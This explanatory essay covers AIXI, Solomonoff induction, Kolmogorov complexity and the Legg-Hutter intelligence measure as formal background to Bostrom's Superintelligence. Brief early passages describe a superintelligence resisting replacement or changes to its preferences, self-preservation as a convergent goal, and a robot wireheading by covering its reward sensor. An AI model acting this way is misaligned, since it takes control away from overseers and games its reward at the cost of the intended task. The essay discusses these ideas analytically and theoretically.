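# Universal intelligence and AIXI as the formal background to Superintelligence (2014)

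## Basic ideas: agents, expected reward, program length and computability

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom judges possible future machines against an ideal agent from mathematics, which cannot exist because no computer could carry out its calculations. Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg worked out most of the theory of such agents between 1964 and 2008. The best known is Hutter's AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. How much we can learn from such an agent about machines people might build depends on the details of the theory, which rest on a few ideas from decision theory and computer science.

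Bostrom's own argument needs little mathematics. He wrote that humans dominate the planet through a modest advantage in general intelligence over other animals. A machine with a similar advantage over humans could become very powerful, and our fate would then depend on its actions, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on ours. He called the task of governing such a machine's actions the control problem. He thought it looked hard, and he expected humanity to get only one try, since an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. He thought a breakthrough was somewhat likely this century but did not claim that one was near. Brundage noted in the review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended the book and that, by Bostrom's account, its ideas had gained traction at major technology companies.

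### Agents, policies and rewards

The theory starts with an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and, in some models, a number called the reward. This description doesn't depend on how the agent or the environment works internally, so the environment can be as small as a board game or as large as the physical world.

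Suppose an agent faces a box with two levers. Its action is to pull left or right, the observation is a light that flashes on the front of the box, and the reward is the number of coins that drop out. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history. "Always pull left" is a policy, and so is "pull right once, keep pulling right if coins drop out, and otherwise pull left from then on".

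Theorists compare policies by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose the left lever always pays 6 coins. The right lever either always pays 10 or never pays, and the two cases are equally likely. For an agent with only one pull, the expected value is 6 coins for the left lever and 5 for the right, so the agent should pull left.

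With two pulls the answer changes. Pulling left twice earns 12. Pulling right first earns 5 on average and shows the agent whether the right lever is good or a dud. If it is good, the agent pulls it again for 10. If it is a dud, the agent goes back to the left lever for 6. The second pull therefore earns 8 on average, which brings the expected total to 13. An agent that maximizes expected reward over several steps will explore without special instructions, provided that what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up. The best first pull depends on how many steps ahead the agent counts reward, so the designer has to choose that number too.

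A reward is a number that the agent receives. A utility function assigns a number to each possible world or history according to how good it is by the agent's own goals, whether or not the agent receives any signal. Suppose one cleaning robot receives a point whenever its dirt sensor reads zero, while another has a utility function that depends on how much dust is left in the house. If tape covers the sensor, the first robot keeps receiving points in a filthy room. The second gains nothing from the tape, at least if its picture of the house is accurate, because the dust is still there. The first robot could learn to gain reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the intended task, which is called wireheading.

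An agent that maximizes reward is a special case of one that maximizes utility, because the total reward in a history is a number assigned to that history. But a utility function can also depend on facts that never appear in the agent's inputs, and the agent then has to estimate them.

Nothing in the arithmetic of expected value restricts which utility function goes into it. Two claims about goals build on that kind of separation, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave both their standard form before the book appeared:

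- The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.
- Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A sand counter without power counts no sand.

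### Learning from evidence

The agent with the two levers started out with the right probabilities. A real one would have to learn them, and the ideal agents in this theory learn by Bayesian updating. The rule is to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then rescale so that the total is one again. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

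P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose now that a good lever pays out on three pulls in four and a poor one on one pull in four. An agent that starts with even odds and sees a payout should raise the probability that the lever is good to 3/4. A second payout raises it to 9/10. If a failure follows the first payout instead, the probability returns to 1/2.

The starting probability, called the prior, can matter a great deal. If the agent starts by giving a lever one chance in a hundred of being good, two payouts in a row raise that only to about one in twelve, and it takes five in a row before the lever is more likely to be good than not. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

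An agent that can cope with every environment needs a prior that gives every hypothesis some probability. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all be equally probable. Solomonoff's universal prior gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. This requires a definition of program length that does not depend on the choice of programming language.

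### Program length

In the 1930s Alan Turing described an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine, that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it on their tape, as a phone can run software that imitates an old games console. A universal machine can therefore run any program. When theorists measure program lengths on a particular universal machine, they call it the reference machine.

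The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. For a string *x* and a reference machine *U*:

K(*x*) = the smallest length(*p*) among all programs *p* with *U*(*p*) = *x*

On a machine that accepts plain commands, "print 7 a million times" produces a string of a million sevens and takes under 200 bits at eight bits per character. A million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die take up about 3.3 million bits, and almost certainly no program for them is much shorter than that. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program produces at most one string, so among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

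The first million digits of pi look like the output of the die, but a short program calculates them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A string's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed its pattern.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on complexity. Putting a translator in front of a program written for one machine lets it run on another, so complexity rises by at most the translator's length. That length is usually small compared with the complexity of a million random digits, but it can exceed the whole complexity of a short string.

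### Uncomputable and intractable

"No computer can do it" can mean that a task would take too much computation in practice, as with playing perfect chess, or that no program could do it even with unlimited time and memory, as with computing the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could in principle play a perfect game. It lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it works backwards from the wins, losses and draws to find the best move now. The rules force every game to end, so the list is finite and the procedure is sure to stop with the right answer. The trouble is its size. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives 10^120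 variations. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon wrote, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. (That is a loose bound; the division comes out nearer 10^106.)

Exhaustive search of chess is intractable, meaning that it is computable in principle but would need more resources than could ever be available. The same procedure plays perfect noughts and crosses on any laptop, because nine squares allow fewer than 400,000 orders of play. A good idea can sometimes make the search unnecessary. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, writing the pile sizes in binary shows who can force a win. Shannon thought that chess probably had no such simple rule, but he did not claim to have proved it.

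An uncomputable quantity is one that no program can calculate, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If somebody had written a checker that always got this right, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. The contrary program takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. It then goes into an endless loop if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops at once if the answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker's answer is, so the answer is wrong. Therefore no such checker can exist.

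Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, for the same reason. The natural way to find the shortest program for a string is to run all programs in order of length and see which ones print it. Some of them never stop. Suppose that a 500-bit program has printed the string while a 300-bit program is still running. The shorter one may be stuck in a loop, or it may be slow and about to print the string, in which case the string's complexity is at most 300 bits. Ruling out the shorter program in every such case would require the checker that Turing proved impossible.

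A second argument shows that no other method can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string either. If a million-bit program could do so, a few added lines could make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. The combined program would be only a little over a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This contradiction rules out the million-bit program, and the same argument rules out longer ones, since the billion can be replaced by a larger number.

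A computer can still approximate the length of the shortest program that prints a string by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the shortest one that has printed the string so far. The recorded length never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. A chess search, by contrast, gives a final answer once it has examined every variation.

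A limit on running time moves a task from one class to the other, because a program that overruns can simply go in the bin:

| Task | Is there a program that always finishes with the right answer? | Could a real computer finish it by trying every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes, in moments |
| Perfect chess | Yes | No, with some 10^120 variations |
| Shortest program for a string, among programs of up to 1,000 bits that stop within a million steps | Yes | No, with some 10^301 programs to try |
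| Shortest program for a string, with no limits | No | No, since some cases never end |

Genewein and colleagues list complexity theory and logic separately among the limits on any future superintelligence. Under complexity theory they put questions such as P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). They add that these limits often concern the worst case, so approximate solutions can do well in practice. They put the halting problem under logic.

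AIXI is uncomputable because its starting probabilities depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Even if it had those probabilities, its planning would be intractable, because it would have to search every possible future, much as Shannon's machine searches every possible game. Faster computers would help somewhat with the planning but would not make the exact probabilities computable.

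## From Solomonoff's prediction rule to AIXI, 1964–2005

AIXI grew out of a theory of prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next symbol of a sequence without any knowledge of its source. The sequence might be a record of wet and dry days written as ones and zeros, or the binary digits of pi. Predicting the next symbol by Bayesian updating requires a list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. Solomonoff put every computer program on the list and based each program's starting probability on its length.

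### Solomonoff induction

Imagine a universal Turing machine that reads its program bit by bit from a tape, and suppose that tosses of a fair coin supply the bits. A particular three-bit program then comes up with probability 1/8, and a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−*n*). The universal prior of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* for which *U*(*p*) begins with *x*

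Here ξ is the Greek letter xi, and *U* is the reference machine. The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to a shorter program already included, since that would count the same coin tosses twice. The shortest program for *x* contributes 2^(−K(*x*)) on its own, so strings with low Kolmogorov complexity start out with high probabilities.

After a string *x*, the predicted probability of a 1 is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* with a 1 added at the end. This is Bayesian updating in another form, because programs whose output conflicts with *x* drop out and the division rescales the weights of the rest. Some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. The philosopher Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that Solomonoff's own account was not fully rigorous and that Levin, a student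 of Kolmogorov, supplied the proper mathematics around 1970.

Three terms of the infinite sum are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the only hypotheses are three programs, of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, so the shortest program starts with 78% of the total. If an observation then contradicts its output, that program is eliminated. The other two weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so after rescaling, the 5-bit program has probability 8/9 and the 8-bit program 1/9.

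In 1978 Solomonoff proved that such forecasts become accurate for every source whose probabilities a program can calculate. Call the true source μ (mu). At each step, take the difference between the forecast probability of a 0 and its true probability, square it, and average over the sequences that the source might have produced. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the bound in this form:

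sum of the expected squared errors over all steps ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

The inequality holds up to an added constant that does not depend on μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities. If that length is 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 347, however long the sequence runs. An expected squared error of 0.01 means the forecast is typically off by a tenth. Errors at least this large can occur at no more than about 35,000 steps, though those steps can fall anywhere in the sequence.

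A deterministic sequence shows why a bound like this holds. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence. That program alone keeps ξ of the sequence so far at 2^(−100) or above. This value is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each bit in turn. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times.

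The argument works for any hypothesis with a positive starting weight, whether or not the weight comes from program length. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The predictor is provably reliable because it includes every computable source, and he finds it unclear what simplicity adds. He also points out that predictors with different reference machines can disagree by any amount on a given sequence, although each has the convergence guarantee.

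No computable predictor can offer that guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the underlying argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Suppose that a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. A programmer could run it and, at each step, write down whichever bit it considers no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program generates it, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this contradiction only because it is uncomputable. A program can produce approximations that eventually converge on its forecast, but anyone who wants to use one has to stop the program at some point. Sterkenburg shows that any computable rule for when to stop loses the guarantee.

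### Hutter's step from prediction to action

An agent's actions change what it later observes, unlike a weather forecast, which does not affect the weather. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's theory with decision theory. Decision theory gives the best action if the environment's true probabilities are known. When they are unknown, Solomonoff's theory offers a substitute, ξ. Hutter put ξ into the decision formula and called the result AIξ, which became AIXI. He developed it in the 2003 article and a 2005 book.

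Suppose that the two surviving programs in the toy example describe an environment in which an agent can take action A or B. A gives a reward of 0.5 whichever program is right. B gives 0.4 if the 5-bit program is right and 1 if the 8-bit program is right. An agent with one action left should take A, because its expected reward is 0.5, while B's is 8/9 × 0.4 + 1/9 × 1, or about 0.47.

With two actions left, it should start with B, just as the agent with two pulls tried the uncertain lever first. The first reward shows which program is right, so the agent can then choose the better action. This gives an expected total of 1.02, compared with exactly 1 for taking A twice.

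These choices depend on the reference machine. If the 8-bit program were 7 bits long on another machine, the two probabilities would be 4/5 and 1/5. Action B would then be worth 0.52, and the agent should take it even with one action left.

AIXI makes the same calculation over all programs and all futures up to a chosen last step *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action at step *k* in one line:

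*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ(*q*) 2^(−length(*q*))

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum takes in only those programs *q* that turn the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ into exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

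1. Take one complete future, with all its actions, observations and rewards up to step *m*. Find every program that reproduces the history so far and then this future, and add up the weights. Programs that conflict with the history contribute nothing, and all of AIXI's learning consists in their dropping out.
2. Multiply the result by the total reward in that future.
3. At the last step, add up these products over everything the environment might return, which amounts to averaging, and choose the last action with the highest result.
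4. Do the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. AIXI takes the present action with the highest value.

Maximizing and averaging must alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the results of its earlier ones. Shannon's perfect chess machine works backwards in the same way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average. The number of possible futures grows just as fast. With two actions and two possible responses per step, there are over a million futures after ten steps and more than 10^60 after a hundred.

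Hutter had a much richer agent in mind, with something like a video camera as its input. Over its life it would meet only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and no complete history would occur twice. This ruled out the usual methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, because they need situations that recur or at least resemble each other in some known way. He expected people to be part of the environment and to give the rewards, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

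The designer still has to choose the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts reward. Hutter called this the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He gave an example in which an infinite horizon fails badly. Suppose an unbroken run of *n* days' work earns the agent *n*² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent that expects to live forever can always do better by working one more day first, so it never takes a holiday or gets any reward. Giving less weight to distant rewards often avoids this problem, but the designer then has to choose how fast the weight falls. Hutter was unsure whether the choice would prove marginal or central.

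### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI is defined so that no policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as the best policy for a weighted mixture of environments. Hutter ranked all agents by the same kind of average, with AIXI at the top, and he and Legg later turned the idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent can have a good average over all environments and still do terribly in the one it is in.

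Hutter wanted more than this. He could show that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, with an error bound much like Solomonoff's. But to make good decisions, AIXI must also accurately predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and it may never get evidence about those.

He gave an example with two environments. In one, a first action of 0 leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a first action of 1 leads to "hell", with no reward ever again. In the other, the results are reversed. The agent can't know which environment it is in before it acts, and either first action leads to hell in one of them, so no agent, including AIXI, can do well in both.

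Even without irreversible mistakes, learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict. Hutter considered environments in which only one action is rewarded, like a lock with one right combination. If the combination has 20 random bits, an agent in the worst case has to try nearly all of the roughly one million possibilities. A predictor facing a sequence with a 20-bit program can give the true next bit a probability of one half or less only about 20 times. Each such failure eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight, whereas a wrong combination may eliminate only one possibility. Hutter concluded that no useful bound for agents can depend on the complexity of the environment alone.

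Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He regarded this as necessary for an optimal agent but did not claim that it was sufficient. He also proved that if some policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, then so does the average reward of a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class. Such classes include many environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. The theorem concerns variants of AIXI with a restricted prior, so it does not carry over to AIXI in every computable environment.

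Hutter's most ambitious statement remained unproved. He wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and labelled this a claim, although he firmly believed it and thought it unlikely that any other unbiased agent would learn faster. In 2012 he still thought AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses than those he had proved. But, as Kim and Lee recount, Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually gets close to the best possible performance in every computable environment. Theorists have since challenged more of the original claims.

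### AIXItl: a version with limits on time and length

AIXI cannot be computed exactly because it depends on ξ, which is uncomputable. As with Solomonoff's forecasts, a program can only approximate the right answer, and Hutter thought the approximations converged far too slowly for practical use.

An obvious remedy is to admit only short, fast programs as hypotheses about the environment. This makes the prior computable, but the agent still has to search every future by brute force. Hutter noted that in chess such an agent would be superior only to other brute-force players, which play very poorly in any reasonable time. He therefore designed AIXItl, an agent that searches through policies directly. It is named after its limits *t* on computing time per step and *l* on program length.

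Every candidate policy in AIXItl is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl would always choose a program with wildly inflated estimates, so it admits only programs proven never to overestimate their own expected reward under ξ. Before it starts, it goes through all strings of a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs, in a fixed logical system, that some program has this property. It discards programs longer than *l* bits. Then, at every step, it runs each remaining program for at most *t* units of time, assigns an estimate of zero to any that has not finished, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

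Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof, as measured by estimated reward rather than the reward the agent actually collects. AIXItl excludes programs without such a proof, however good they are.

AIXItl's computing time per step grows as *t* × 2^*l*, and the search for proofs takes additional time. For programs of just 100 bytes, there are more than 10^240 candidates at every step. Hutter compared the approach to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare. AIXItl is computable, unlike AIXI, but still intractable. Its value is theoretical, since it shows that an agent with a precise optimality guarantee can exist as a program, but it did not make running such an agent any more practical.

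### The Monte Carlo approximation

Veness, Ng and colleagues, including Hutter, presented the first AIXI-based agent that could learn a range of games on an ordinary workstation in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). They described AIXI as an "optimality notion", a phrase Bostrom would also use. They meant a principle that defines the best behaviour if computation is unlimited, and that can guide the design of practical programs. Their program, MC-AIXI, keeps the structure of the AIXI equation but replaces both of its computationally demanding parts.

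For learning, it replaces the set of all programs with rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments. There are still far too many of these rules to check one by one, so it uses context tree weighting, a method from data compression, to calculate their weighted average exactly without listing them. Rules with a larger structure get less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

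To plan, MC-AIXI uses its learned model to simulate hundreds or thousands of random futures from the current situation. It simulates more futures for actions that have done well so far, then takes the action with the best average result. Programs for the board game Go had already used this technique, Monte Carlo tree search, successfully. In the experiments, MC-AIXI planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead.

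Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. Eight of them had a known standard of good play, and on these it came close to the optimum, given enough experience and search. The requirements varied widely, as these four cases show:

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
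| Two doors, one of which hides a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a pack of three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

Two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, did no better than MC-AIXI on any problem the team tested them on. The contribution of planning is less clear. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner, the results hardly changed on most problems. The main exception was a version of the tiger game in which the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. In that game, the average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The researchers attributed the small differences elsewhere to their modest choice of tests, in which learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

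The ninth problem was a version of the game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, food within a few squares, and ghosts or food in its line of sight. Veness and colleagues reported that it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

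The experiment departed from the theory on exploration. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead assigns little value to information that will become useful later, so the team made MC-AIXI take random actions during training, almost all the time at first and less often later. Veness and colleagues listed this way of exploring as one of their two main limitations, since the full Bayesian solution was intractable for all but unrealistically short horizons. The other was the narrow set of prediction rules, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

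In 2012, Hutter saw the Pacman result as only a beginning. He thought a variant of the program could feasibly learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and wrote that this would be sensational. But according to Kim and Lee, the dominant reinforcement learning methods by 2026 learned policies or action values directly from experience, without the explicit model of the environment that both AIXI and its Monte Carlo approximation rely on.

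## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, 2005–2011

Hutter's theory already ranked agents by their expected reward under the universal prior, with AIXI at the top. Shane Legg, who worked with Hutter at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, helped him turn this ranking into a definition of intelligence for any machine. They published a sketch in 2005, a short paper in 2006 and the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They could not use IQ, because an IQ score compares a person with a group, and the population of machines keeps changing.

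### From a survey of definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter started by collecting other people's definitions of intelligence. *A collection of definitions of intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy. Their main argument relies on ten of them, all from psychologists and all, in Legg and Hutter's view, similar in outlook. One defines intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, another as the ability to solve new problems.

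Legg and Hutter found that the ten definitions had features in common. Each describes an individual dealing with something external, such as a situation or a problem. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal. The emphasis on learning makes sense only if the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

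Legg and Hutter dealt with less convenient definitions separately. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", they wrote, would still require a definition of abstract thinking. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" raised the question of whether a child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

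The agreement between the psychologists' definitions and the formula is weaker evidence than it seems. Legg and Hutter openly derived their measure from the ranking in Hutter's theory, so they knew which formula the survey had to lead to, and they chose ten definitions that fit it. Still, the sentence is a fair summary of a mainstream view.

### The parts of the formula

Legg and Hutter then translated the sentence phrase by phrase. They replaced "goals" with rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions. Animal psychologists have the same difficulty and use food as a reward, though an animal may still fail because it never worked out what the task was.

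Legg and Hutter formalized "a wide range of environments" as all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate. These include random environments such as a series of fair coin tosses, because a short program can output the probability of heads, one half, even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter left out all other environments because no computer could run a test in them. They saw this as a small loss, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

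Legg and Hutter defined "ability to achieve" as the agent's expected total reward, called the value of its policy in that environment. This required them to decide how to compare early and late rewards. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps at 0.2 per step and then earns 1 per step. The first leads by 90 to 36 in total reward after 100 steps, but the second overtakes it after 640.

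Hutter had left the designer to choose how far ahead to count rewards. Legg and Hutter removed that setting by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. These include environments that give nearly all their reward in ten steps and others that give nothing for a million steps and then a reward of 1, so the measure covers both quick and patient agents. The choice has not quite disappeared, because the weights of the environments now determine how much early and late rewards matter.

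Some weighting is unavoidable, since the class is infinite and its members can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that use Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an IQ test would mark that answer wrong. They therefore gave each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The whole measure is then:

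Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, π stands for the agent's policy, and V(π, μ) is the value of that policy in environment μ. The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

Because of the weights, an agent can act intelligently and still lose. Legg and Hutter imagined a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Answering "yes" wins the note in every round except the thirteenth, when the man shoots a player who says "yes". A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" in that round and live. A program for this game needs extra bits to encode the exception, so the game gets less weight than the same game without the gun, and a player who learns the pattern does better on average.

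### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B, while a generalist scores 0.9 in both.

| Agent | Value in A | Value in B | Total if A has 2 bits and B has 5 | Total if A has 5 bits and B has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
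| Generalist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.253 | 0.253 |

The generalist wins in both cases, but only narrowly in the first. If B had 6 bits instead of 5, the generalist would score 0.239 and lose. A specialist in very simple environments can therefore beat an agent with broader skills. Changing the reference machine changes the program lengths, so it can also reorder the agents. Leike and Hutter proved a theorem about this dependence in 2015.

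Agents that specialize in complex environments get low scores. If the shortest program for the rules of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore ranked Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

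*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that this weighting is a defect, because environments with a complexity of 100 or below determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent with a high score must do well in most simple environments and many moderately complex ones, and would be very useful. That is plausible near the top of the scale, but lower down a small advantage in trivial environments can outweigh a great deal of skill at anything people care about.

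They also described a series of increasingly intelligent agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. (The lowest score, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, belongs to a version of AIXI that minimizes reward, and it is as hard to achieve as the highest.) The table-keeping learner ranks higher, and it improves further if it remembers two steps instead of one, since it can then learn to alternate between two actions. An agent that looks two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing earns no reward but sliding down earns more than the agent would have earned by resting at the bottom.

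These rankings rest on informal arguments, since nobody can calculate the totals. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They did not know where humans would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

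Imagine that somebody draws an environment at random, with a probability equal to its weight, and puts the agent in it without saying which one it is. If the weights add up to less than 1, some draws produce no environment and no reward. The agent's expected reward in this lottery is exactly its score on the measure. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wrote the step as an equation:

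Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ)

Here ξ is the weighted mixture of all the environments. The two sides are equal because expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so averaging a policy's values across environments gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first. AIXI is defined as the policy with the greatest expected reward in this mixture, so it has the highest possible score, provided, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

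This means that AIXI ranks first because of how Legg and Hutter set up the measure, so its rank is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. An agent with the top score can also fail completely in a particular environment, as in Hutter's heaven and hell example. If A and B were such a pair, with a total reward of 1 in heaven, the best agent would act as if it were in A, the simpler one. It would score 0.25 and get no reward in B.

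Legg and Hutter also cited AIXI's optimality theorems to show that agents with very high scores would be powerful and general. The theorems partly support this claim, but the strongest one applies to Bayesian agents with a narrower prior than AIXI's.

### The objections of 2007

By 2007 Legg and Hutter had presented their measure of intelligence at several conferences and knew the usual objections. Some people thought it was obviously wrong but could not say why, even when one of the pair chased a critic down the street begging for an explanation. Others thought it was obviously right and already well known.

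Nobody can calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test, and compared intelligence with randomness. By the standard definition, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians use a limited set of tests. If those tests were the definition, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Legg and Hutter preferred to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

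This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, but it is less helpful for comparing two machines. Approximations are possible, but without a way to tell how close they are, a ranking of two similar agents may always be provisional. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable quantity that also counts a program's running time. That would make a test possible, but the test would measure something slightly different.

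Several earlier definitions had required an intelligent system to make good use of limited time and memory. Legg and Hutter called this requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They accepted that even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

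The rat example is persuasive, but the claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. In the formula, the environment waits until the agent acts, so an agent could think for a billion years over each move without lowering its score. Such an agent would fail at almost everything in the real world, so the score does not automatically reflect real limits. A designer with a fixed budget needs to know how much performance a machine gives for its computation. Legg and Hutter agreed that finding efficient algorithms was a key goal of AI, but denied that efficiency was part of what "intelligence" means.

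They added that the measure does test how quickly an agent learns from data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. He also rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He argued that any measure needs a defined range of tasks, and he chose tasks relevant to humans.

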